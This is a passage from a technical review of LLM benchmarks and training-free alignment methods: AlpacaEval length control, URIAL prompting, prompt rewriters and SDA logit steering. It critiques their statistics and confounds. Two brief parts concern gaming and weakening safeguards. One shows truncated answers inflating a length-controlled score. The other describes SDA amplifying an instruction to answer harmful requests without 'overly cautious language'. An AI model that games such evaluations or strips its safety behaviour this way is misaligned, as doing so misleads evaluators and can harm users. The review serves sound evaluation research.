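P(win) = logistic( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number u into a probability. The letter m stands for the tested model, b for the baseline, and x for the prompt.

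The first part, θₘ − θ_b, is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the effect levels off once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The last part accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, γₓ, which may affect the two models differently. For example, if the baseline is especially good at code, its opponents will do worse on coding prompts whatever the length of their answers.

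To get the length-controlled figure, the program sets ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the remaining predictions over all prompts:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of logistic( θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Suppose the quality term for some prompt is −0.4, the difficulty term is 0, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61, and the total is 0.21, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the model appeared slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

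The result still behaves like a win rate. It lies between 0% and 100%, a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the earlier scores.

The correction for answer length can be larger than the gain a typical paper claims. A Mistral-based system that picked the best of 16 drafts averaged 2,616 characters per answer, and the correction lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. Falcon-7B-Instruct averaged 478 characters, and its win rate rose from 2.1% to 4.0%. A paper that gives only an "AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate" should specify whether the figure is raw or length-corrected, especially as some tools, including EvalScope, calculate only the raw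 one.

Length control has weaknesses. In the table, asking for detail still raised Claude 2.1's score by 5 points. The method also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, but a longer answer may be better because it includes a step that the shorter one left out. It can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

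### How well the scores match human votes

Chatbot Arena provides the human votes against which these tests are compared. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before seeing which models wrote them. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. The organisers convert the votes into Elo ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings gives the expected win rate of one against the other. The site is now called Arena, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows new models joining in autumn 2026.

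Human votes are an imperfect measure of quality. Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard" because visitors may judge by surface features and miss factual errors. Its ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena traced part of a shift in scores to a website redesign.

Dubois and colleagues report that length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and 1 means they are identical. With the 38 models compared here, a model's two ranks typically differ by about four places at 0.94 and about two at 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

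The figure also depends on which models are compared. A list that runs from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 is fairly easy to rank. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compared only 20 top models and reported correlations of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.913 for MT-Bench and 0.941 for Arena-Hard v0.1. LMSYS developed Arena-Hard, so it had an interest in the result. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the Arena-Hard paper, reported 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena's rankings.

 

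All these correlations concern rankings of different models. A paper on a training-free method makes a narrower claim, that the method improves one small model's answers, and a high correlation across models doesn't establish that. If the method mainly adds features that make the judge more likely to choose an answer, the win rate can rise without a matching rise in human votes. Dubois and colleagues make a similar point about length, which may predict human preferences well at first and less well once developers optimise for the benchmark.

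The correlation of 0.98 was also established only for AlpacaEval's default judge and baseline. Tsai and colleagues used AlpacaEval's prompts and length control, but with GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4o or GPT-4-0613 as the baseline. They point out that the correlation Dubois and colleagues found therefore doesn't carry over to their own results. The same caution applies to anyone who has had to replace the default judge since OpenAI withdrew it.

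Tsai and colleagues also found that the standard error AlpacaEval prints next to the length-controlled win rate is misleading. In their runs it was never above 0.26 points, compared with up to 1.9 points for the raw win rate. The smaller number measures how closely the regression fits the verdicts and doesn't show how much the result would change with other prompts. Their trained 8B model had a length-controlled win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had 41.4%. If each win rate had an error of 0.26 points, the 3.9-point gap would be more than ten times the gap's standard error. If the true sampling error is close to the 1.8 points of the raw win rate, the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and chance could explain it. A researcher could get a proper estimate by resampling the 805 prompts many times and refitting the regression to each sample.

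## Can a few examples in the prompt replace instruction tuning?

The easiest training-free method is to change the prompt. If the prompt contains several questions with good answers and then a new question, a base model is likely to continue with another good answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023) used it to test how far a base model could get without tuning. The paper reported that its prompt, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), matched or beat some instruct models. Later tests on MT-Bench found that URIAL usually falls well short of instruct models.

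### How URIAL works

Without help, a base model may repeat the question, invent further questions, add background nobody asked for, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful. URIAL puts the same text before every question to prevent this. The text begins with rules that tell the model to be helpful, honest and safe, and that allow it to refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues adapted these from the standing instructions for Llama-2-Chat. Three example questions and answers follow:

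1. A user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer declines, suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft, and warns about the consequences of violence.
2. A user asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer lists six lawful techniques.
3. A user asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer lists five, with a short explanation of each.

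All three answers open with a greeting. Two are numbered lists with a short title for each point and a closing invitation to ask more questions. Lin and colleagues copied this style from ChatGPT and similar assistants. The rules and examples take up 1,011 tokens and never change, so a program can process them once and reuse the result for every question.

### The token-by-token evidence

Lin and colleagues expected a few examples in the prompt to work because of a comparison between instruct models and their base models. They had the instruct model answer a prompt with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the instruct model had chosen. For example, Llama-2-Chat described the creators of Superman as "two American comic book artists". After "comic book", the base model ranked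 "artists" third, with a probability of 13.2%, behind "writers" at 58.2%.

Across 1,000 prompts, the instruct model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", or were part of refusals. The two models' choices also matched more often later in the answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. This view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, comes from *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and got a capable assistant.

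The comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always sees the instruct model's answer up to that point and never has to start or plan an answer itself. A small share of tokens can also matter a lot. In a 250-token answer, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and one of them could be the digit that makes a calculation wrong or the "cannot" that makes the answer a refusal.

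*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar measurement, which suggests that prompting and fine-tuning change a model differently. The researchers measured how far each one shifted the next-token probabilities of Mistral-7B-v0.2 on 25 example answers. The URIAL prompt shifted the probabilities for the first few tokens and then had almost no effect. Fine-tuning had a larger average effect that lasted through the answer, even with only three training examples.

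### Scores on the URIAL team's own test

Lin and colleagues evaluated URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 prompts they assembled. GPT-4 scored answers to the 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored answers to the 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Model | Base model, question only | Base model with URIAL | Instruct model |
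|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, for comparison | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered. With examples in a plain style, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. It scored 3.72 when the examples were the question–answer pairs most similar to each new question, retrieved from a pool of 800,000. The choice of questions seemed less important, since Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with a second set of three examples in the URIAL style. Increasing the number of examples to eight raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its other five scores.

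These results have three weaknesses. URIAL's examples demonstrate the same qualities that the judge scores, including engagement and depth. The base models also ran with a repetition penalty of 1.1, while the instruct models had none. Finally, human annotators saw a much smaller difference. They compared about 100 pairs of answers from Mistral-7B with URIAL and from its instruct version, and called 71.1% of them ties. URIAL won 20.0% and lost 8.9%, a win rate of 55.6% with ties counted as half. With so few decided pairs, chance could plausibly explain the lead.

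Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. They write that coding, mathematics and agents may still need it.

### The same prompt on MT-Bench

Only 8% of the prompts in just-eval-instruct come from MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers in a two-turn conversation from 1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL with the developers' own instruct models on all of MT-Bench, using some scores published by the URIAL project.

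| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | URIAL, average | Instruct, first turn | Instruct, second turn | Instruct, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 4.83 | 7.14 | 5.91 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 8.29 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.13 | 8.27 | 7.73 | 8.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 | 6.85 |
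| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 8.06 | 7.21 | 7.64 |

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the only small model here that scores higher with URIAL than after tuning, and only in the first turn. It is also one of the models Lin and colleagues used to support their argument. Its instruct version is a weak baseline, since Mistral's next instruct version scored 0.79 points higher.

The MT-Bench results don't support Lin and colleagues' argument that tuning matters less when the base model is strong. The gap between URIAL and the instruct model was 1.70 points for Llama-2-7B, 2.11 for Llama-3-8B and 1.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even the base version of GPT-4 scored only 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023.

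URIAL does worse in the second turn, where Llama-3.1-8B trailed the instruct model by 2.42 points, compared with 1.32 in the first. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was because each URIAL example has only one question and answer, so they had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each. That raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate heading raised the second-turn score to 6.71 and the average over both turns to 6.97, still about a point below the instruct model. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the same additions raised the average from 6.27 to 6.76. Six extra examples worked no better than three.

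URIAL is also of little use for a model that already has tuning. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, it lowered the average from 7.55 to 7.21.

### How much of the gain comes from decoding?

URIAL's code for MT-Bench uses a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, while the benchmark's defaults vary the temperature by type of question and apply no penalty. Zhao and colleagues ran the base Mistral-7B-v0.2 model with URIAL's settings. It scored 6.61 in the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt.

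Without URIAL, the base model's score depended strongly on the decoding settings, especially temperature. At high temperatures, a single unlikely token can make the rest of a base model's answer go wrong. With URIAL, the score was stable except at the most random setting, and the instruct model did about equally well at every setting. A fair test of URIAL therefore has to use the same settings with and without it.

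In a second set of runs with the same decoding settings, Zhao and colleagues reported both turns:

| Model | Untreated | With URIAL | Instruct model | Share of the gap that URIAL closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.10 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | 6.13 | 8.00 | 18% |

The shares are low partly because URIAL barely helps in the second turn. For Mistral, it lowered the score slightly, from 5.68 to 5.55.

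On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, the examples made a large difference. Without them, the two base models had length-controlled win rates of 2.9% and 3.0%. URIAL raised these to 8.2% for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 7.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. An untreated base model can apparently write answers that a judge finds acceptable on their own but that almost never beat GPT-4 Turbo's. AlpacaEval also has only one turn, so URIAL's main weakness doesn't affect the result. Good decoding settings may be enough for a passable MT-Bench score, but adding examples still helps.

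### What the model picks up from the examples

Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt matter. Removing the rules made little difference to the MT-Bench scores. They then kept the three examples but changed how the questions and answers matched, with these first-turn scores:

| Content of the examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
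| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers to questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers to questions of another type | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone gave nearly the full benefit, so the base model seems to learn mainly what an answer looks like. But if the examples pair a question with the wrong kind of answer, such as a poem after a coding question, the model does worse than with no examples. This was surprising because earlier research on classification had found that wrong labels in the examples hardly mattered. In a longer prompt with six examples, moving each answer to the next question cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1.

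### More examples, and better ones

Zhao and colleagues tested whether using more than three examples would help further. They drew random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, using up to 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a longer context window. First-turn scores improved at first but levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and Llama's fell slightly beyond 100. Second-turn scores declined as the number of examples grew, eventually falling below those of the untreated models.

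They next searched for the best examples to add to URIAL. They added each of 100 SkillMix examples separately, ran MT-Bench with each resulting prompt and kept the prompt with the highest first-turn score. They then repeated the search to choose a fifth and a sixth example.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT-Bench first turn | Mistral-7B-v0.2, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench first turn | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
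|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.2% | 6.95 | 7.3% |
| URIAL + 1 selected example | 7.52 | 7.5% | 7.61 | 8.6% |
| URIAL + 2 selected examples | 7.47 | 7.8% | 7.77 | 8.2% |
| URIAL + 3 selected examples | 7.43 | 8.6% | 7.81 | 8.2% |

The search picked the best of 100 prompts by their MT-Bench scores on 80 questions, so some of the large gains on that benchmark will come from luck and from a fit with those particular questions. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge during the search and GPT-4 for the final scores, which reduces overfitting to one judge but not to the questions. On AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.3 points, about the size of one standard error at these win rates.

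Three random SkillMix examples, used without URIAL's, scored 12.5% on AlpacaEval with Mistral and 11.6% with Llama, higher than any of the selected prompts. Ten random examples scored about 15% with either model. Part of this advantage may come from style, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and an early version of it is AlpacaEval's default judge and baseline.

The selected examples also transferred poorly between models. When Zhao and colleagues tested examples chosen for Mistral on a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, some combinations scored slightly higher than URIAL on MT-Bench and others slightly lower.

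Someone with a few good examples could also fine-tune a model on them. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting with SkillMix examples and training on them gave almost the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, and training scored higher beyond that. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best result. Training was better in the second turn on both models, although SkillMix contains only single-turn examples. Prompting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone with a handful of examples who needs single answers, but not for longer conversations.

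### Restyled examples

Lin and colleagues wrote their examples by hand. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, tried to work out which features of an example help and to produce them automatically. They measured the effect of a single example by having a base model answer 50 questions with and without it:

value impact = average over the questions of (score with the example − score without it)

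GPT-4o gave the scores, using Lin and colleagues' six criteria. The best examples had long answers, a human tone, or an introduction followed by steps and a summary. For harmful requests, the best answers refused but still offered useful information. Hua and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite high-scoring examples in these styles and searched for good sets of three. One of their sets contains only helpful answers, and another includes a refusal.

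The table compares these sets with URIAL on three 7B base models. The first two tests use a scale of 1 to 5 and MT-Bench uses 1 to 10.

| Model | just-eval-instruct: URIAL / RIDE with refusal | AlpacaEval prompts: URIAL / RIDE helpful only | MT-Bench: URIAL / RIDE helpful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 / 4.16 | 3.99 / 4.08 | 4.70 / 4.93 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.50 / 4.60 | 4.34 / 4.56 | 6.46 / 6.74 |
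| OLMo-7B | 3.51 / 3.48 | 3.56 / 3.62 | 3.53 / 3.85 |

The gains are small, and no single set of examples achieves all of them. The helpful-only set does best on two of the tests but lowers the safety score on just-eval-instruct, from 4.42 to 2.81 for Llama-2-7B and from 4.89 to 4.13 for Mistral. Because GPT-4o both rewrote the examples and judged the answers, the method may be partly fitted to GPT-4o's scoring. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may give high scores to styles that people don't prefer, and they recommend human evaluation.

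The RIDE paper also claims that its method improves quality without making answers longer, but the helpful-only set made all three models' answers longer on the AlpacaEval prompts. Mistral's average rose from 197 to 277 words. The abstract also swaps two of the gains it reports. The 0.22-point improvement was on the AlpacaEval prompts, and the 0.10-point improvement was on just-eval-instruct.

### Rewriting the user's question

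Instead of adding examples, a system can rewrite the question before passing it to the model. Cheng and colleagues trained a rewriter to do this in Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO). Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, argue that BPO's training data didn't make clear what a better prompt is. To build their own data, they had GPT-4 revise 10,000 prompts step by step, following a stated principle at each step, such as adding background, asking for clarification or improving the tone. Llama-3.1-8B answered each version three times, and they used the average score from a reward model to choose which revisions to pursue. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to produce the best versions and avoid the worst.

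The rewriters were tested with Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the base version, on four sets of prompts. The table gives the share of outright wins against GPT-4o's answers.

| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna Eval | Self-Instruct Eval | Dolly Eval | BPO Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| BPO | 3.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| P-Aligner | 6.3% | 22.2% | 37.0% | 27.5% |
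| URIAL | 5.0% | 14.7% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| URIAL + BPO | 5.0% | 14.7% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| URIAL + P-Aligner | 5.0% | 20.2% | 40.0% | 32.5% |

URIAL, which involves no training, beat BPO on all four sets, and adding BPO to it made almost no difference. P-Aligner did better, averaging 23.2% to URIAL's 14.4%. Combining P-Aligner and URIAL raised the average only to 24.4%, so much of their benefit seems to overlap.

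P-Aligner's gain doesn't show what an 8B base model can do without training, because a trained 3B instruct model first rewrites every question and can add context or hints. As with proxy-tuning, a fair test would also have the helper model answer the questions itself. Song and colleagues mainly compare their rewriter with the original prompts and BPO. The win rates are also not corrected for length, and a rewritten prompt that asks for more detail will probably get a longer answer. With GPT-4 Turbo as the answering model, P-Aligner raised the win rate on Dolly Eval from 4.5% to 68.5%. A change that large from rewording alone suggests that the judge's verdicts depend heavily on how full an answer is. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, which Song and colleagues say is because its prompts are already clear and specific.

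### Is tuning superficial?

URIAL's results support the superficial alignment hypothesis only if the scores reflect more than style. Researchers at Scale AI tested this with tasks that have right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

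P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant for each model and task, so every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. In Llama-3-8B, most formatting errors were gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. This suggests that tuning teaches more than a format, since performance should otherwise level off after a few examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples, which teach a general assistant style, and another on 1,000 maths problems with worked solutions. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the LIMA model answered 14.7% of questions correctly and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. It evidently favoured a conversational style even when the answer was wrong. GPT-4o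 did favour the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, but a high score from a judge model is still poor evidence that a prompt has replaced what tuning teaches about reasoning.

The MT-Bench categories show a similar split between style and reasoning. With URIAL, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.00 on humanities questions, close to the instruct model's 9.80. The gap was larger in maths (3.25 against 6.50) and coding (4.35 against 6.40).

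These results rule out the claim that a few examples are enough for every task, but they don't prove that tuning creates the missing abilities. It may make existing ones easier to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this distinction measurable. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights:

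C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(p) : score of p on task T, given weights θ, ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights, so the definition allows several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis to be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum size, but any working program gives an upper limit. URIAL's 671-word prompt would be a program of a few kilobytes.

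Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on maths, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. These results suggest that the abilities are largely present after pretraining, in line with the hypothesis, but that a short prompt can't always bring them out.

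This evidence is more recent than the URIAL comparisons, whose newest small base model is Llama-3.1-8B from July 2024. But it measures how much information a model needs to adapt, and doesn't directly test how a fixed set of examples compares with the developer's own tuning on current models.

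## How much is gained by changing the next-token probabilities?

Some methods change the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, rather than rewording the prompt. Most of them compute two sets of probabilities for the same position and use the difference between them. In Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment (SDA), both sets come from one model, which reads the question once with an instruction and once without it. Proxy-tuning, weak-to-strong search and alignment-aware decoding get the difference from a model that someone has already tuned. SDA has the most striking headline figure, a 64.4% gain in helpfulness, but some of that gain probably comes from the instruction itself.

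### How SDA amplifies an instruction

A model that reads "respond with compassion" before a question gives some tokens a higher probability than it otherwise would. SDA pushes the probabilities further in the same direction. The procedure that Xia and Deng describe begins with a draft, which the model writes without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gives the draft a score S of up to 100, and the program converts the score into a factor a:

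a = 2 · ( 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 100/S)) − 0.5 )

A perfect score of 100 gives a = 0, a score of 80 gives 0.12, 50 gives 0.46, and 10 gives almost 1. The model then writes a new answer. For each token, it computes P₁, the probabilities given the question alone, and P₂, the probabilities given the instruction and the question. The program combines them:

log P = log P₂ + k · a · (log P₂ − log P₁)

The user sets the strength k, and Xia and Deng used 2. If the draft was perfect, a is zero and the program uses P₂ unchanged, so the model always receives the instruction. The worse the draft, the further the program moves beyond P₂.

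The last step sets the temperature separately for every token:

T = T₀ · 0.5^(JS / σ), but never below 0.2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much P₁ and P₂ differ. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no tokens in common:

JS = ½ Σ P₁ log(P₁ / M) + ½ Σ P₂ log(P₂ / M), where M = (P₁ + P₂) / 2

According to the extended version of Xia and Deng's paper, the starting temperature T₀ was 0.6 and σ was 0.01.

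Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 without the instruction, and 0.6 and 0.4 with it. The draft scored 50, so a is 0.46. With k = 1, the two tokens get these weights:

first token: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.4)^0.46 = 0.72

second token: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.6)^0.46 = 0.33

Dividing by the total gives the first token a probability of about 0.69. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.020, so the formula gives a temperature of 0.15. That is below the minimum of 0.2, so the temperature is set to 0.2, which raises the first token's probability to 0.98.

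| Source of the probabilities | First token at temperature 0.6 | First token at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone (P₁) | 34% | 12% |
| Instruction and question (P₂) | 66% | 88% |
| SDA with k = 1 | 79% | 98% |
| SDA with k = 2 | 87% | 99.7% |

In this example, adding the instruction makes a bigger difference than amplifying it, and lowering the temperature also has a large effect. At these settings, the temperature falls to its lower limit once the divergence reaches 0.016, about 2% of the maximum. SDA therefore comes close to greedy decoding wherever the instruction noticeably changes the next-token probabilities.

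### What the 64.4% measures

Xia and Deng tested SDA on eight tuned models, six of which had 14 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4.1 scored the untreated model's answer and SDA's answer together, each from 0 to 100, and a difference of one point or less counted as a tie. The percentages are net win rates over the untreated model, so 64.4% is equivalent to an ordinary win rate of 82.2% and doesn't mean that the answers became 64.4% more helpful.

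The helpfulness figure averages only two tests, replying to people who describe an emotional situation and summarizing dialogues. It also excludes questions where Xia and Deng judged an answer to be gibberish or completely irrelevant. With those included, the average is 61.2%. Their headline figure for honesty, 30%, also comes from the filtered results, and the unfiltered figure is 28.4%. For harmlessness, the headline 11.5% matches the unfiltered results, and the filtered average is about 10.6%. All three headline figures are the higher of the filtered and unfiltered averages.

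The table gives both versions for the six small models, with all questions first and the filtered results second.

| Model | Empathy | Summaries | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Honesty, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.2 / 92.2 | 23.4 / 23.4 | 13.0 / 13.2 | 5.8 / 5.7 | 27.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 87.1 / 87.1 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.1 / 8.1 | 52.7 / 52.1 |
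| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.1 / 92.1 | 30.4 / 30.4 | 8.1 / 9.8 | −8.6 / −1.9 | 32.4 / 34.9 |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 64.5 / 91.6 | 48.9 / 48.8 | 22.6 / 24.0 | 25.0 / 34.9 | 22.2 / 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.9 / 66.2 | 47.0 / 44.8 | 14.3 / 13.6 | 20.9 / 21.1 | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.0 / 84.1 | 60.6 / 60.6 | 25.4 / 14.4 | 21.1 / −0.7 | 21.7 / 15.9 |

Xia and Deng say the filter is needed because the untreated model occasionally produces gibberish. That explanation fits the 14B DeepSeek model on HarmfulQA, where SDA's lead disappears once the filter removes those answers, but it doesn't fit the Vicuna models. If the untreated Vicuna-13B had written the gibberish, SDA would have won those comparisons, and removing them would have lowered its score, but its empathy score rose from 64.5% to 91.6%. Even if SDA lost every comparison that the filter removed, these must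 have made up at least 14% of the total. One of the published examples of a removed answer is a garbled copy of the alignment instruction, which suggests that SDA sometimes causes the gibberish. Users would encounter these answers too, so the unfiltered figures are the better guide.

Much of SDA's average lead comes from empathy. Its lead is far smaller on summaries and smaller still on harmlessness. On the first 100 prompts of HelpSteer, another helpfulness dataset, Llama-2-13B-Chat with SDA had a net win rate of 32.3% over the same model without SDA, compared with 87.1% on the empathy test.

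Xia and Deng also measured helpfulness on harmful requests, which the 64.4% excludes. They replaced the safety instruction with one that told the model to give specific, step-by-step answers and avoid "overly cautious language". Across all eight models, SDA's unfiltered net win rate for helpfulness was 37.7% on BeaverTails and 46.8% on HarmfulQA. They present this as evidence of flexible control, but it also means the method can amplify an instruction to be less careful.

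### Would the instruction alone have done as well?

The untreated model apparently received only the question, since Xia and Deng describe it as having no alignment applied and define P₁ as the distribution without an instruction. Neither their main results nor their ablations (tests that remove one part of the method at a time) include a model that received the instruction in its prompt without amplification. The reported gain therefore combines the effect of adding the instruction with the effect of amplifying it.

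The prompt could account for much of the gain, because its instructions resemble the judge's criteria. For empathetic replies, the model is instructed to offer compassion, emotional validation and practical guidance, and the judge's prompt lists emotional support, validation and the quality of guidance. For summaries, the model is instructed to write one that "would score highly on clarity, relevance, and completeness". GPT-4.1, the final judge, also scores the first drafts, using nearly the same prompts. SDA therefore steers most strongly on the questions where GPT-4.1 scored the untreated model's answer low.

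The ablations, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate the logit shift from the temperature rule:

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and logit shift, against untreated | 57.9% | 5.3% | 25.9% |
| Full SDA, against instruction and logit shift | 17.9% | −2.1% | 5.7% |

In a direct comparison, SDA is more helpful with the temperature rule than without it. But its net win rate over the untreated model is 57.8% with the rule, almost the same as without it. The rule seems to improve answers mainly on questions where SDA would have beaten the untreated model anyway. These tests also don't show whether a fixed low temperature would have worked equally well.

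Xia and Deng tested values of k from 1 to 4 on the first 100 questions of each dataset, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They did not test k = 0, which would have left only the instruction and the temperature rule.

| Test | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 96% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Summaries | 16% | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| Harmlessness, BeaverTails | 7% | 2% | −8% | 4% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 5% | 7% | 2% | −5% |
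| Honesty | 23% | 40% | 19% | 1% |

With 100 questions, a net win rate near zero can have a standard error of up to 10 points, so many of these differences could be chance. The fall in honesty from 40% to 1% is too large to be chance. Empathy was highest at the weakest setting, which suggests that the instruction itself produces most of the gain in empathy. Amplification may also make the model echo its instruction. When asked what happens if you cross paths with a black cat, the untreated model joked about whiskers. SDA's answer correctly treated the belief as superstition, but ended with advice much like its instruction, to rely on credible sources and verified knowledge.

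Xia and Deng also compared SDA with Aligner-7B, a model trained to rewrite another model's answers. Across all eight models, SDA's filtered net win rate over Aligner was about 71.7% for helpfulness, and the two were nearly tied on harmlessness. This doesn't replace the missing comparison, because Aligner apparently didn't receive the task's instruction either. In one example, where a lonely user had only animals for company, Aligner returned the untreated model's list of ten hobbies almost word for word, while SDA's answer was sympathetic and asked how the user felt. A plain instruction to be sympathetic might have had the same effect.

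### Borrowing the difference from a tuned model

A tuned model and its untuned version can supply a similar difference. Proxy-tuning, which Liu and colleagues applied to Llama-2, adds the difference between a small chat model and its untuned twin to a larger untuned model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), give the general form, which they call emulated fine-tuning:

log P = log P(target) + (1/β) · (log P(tuned helper) − log P(untuned helper)) + constant

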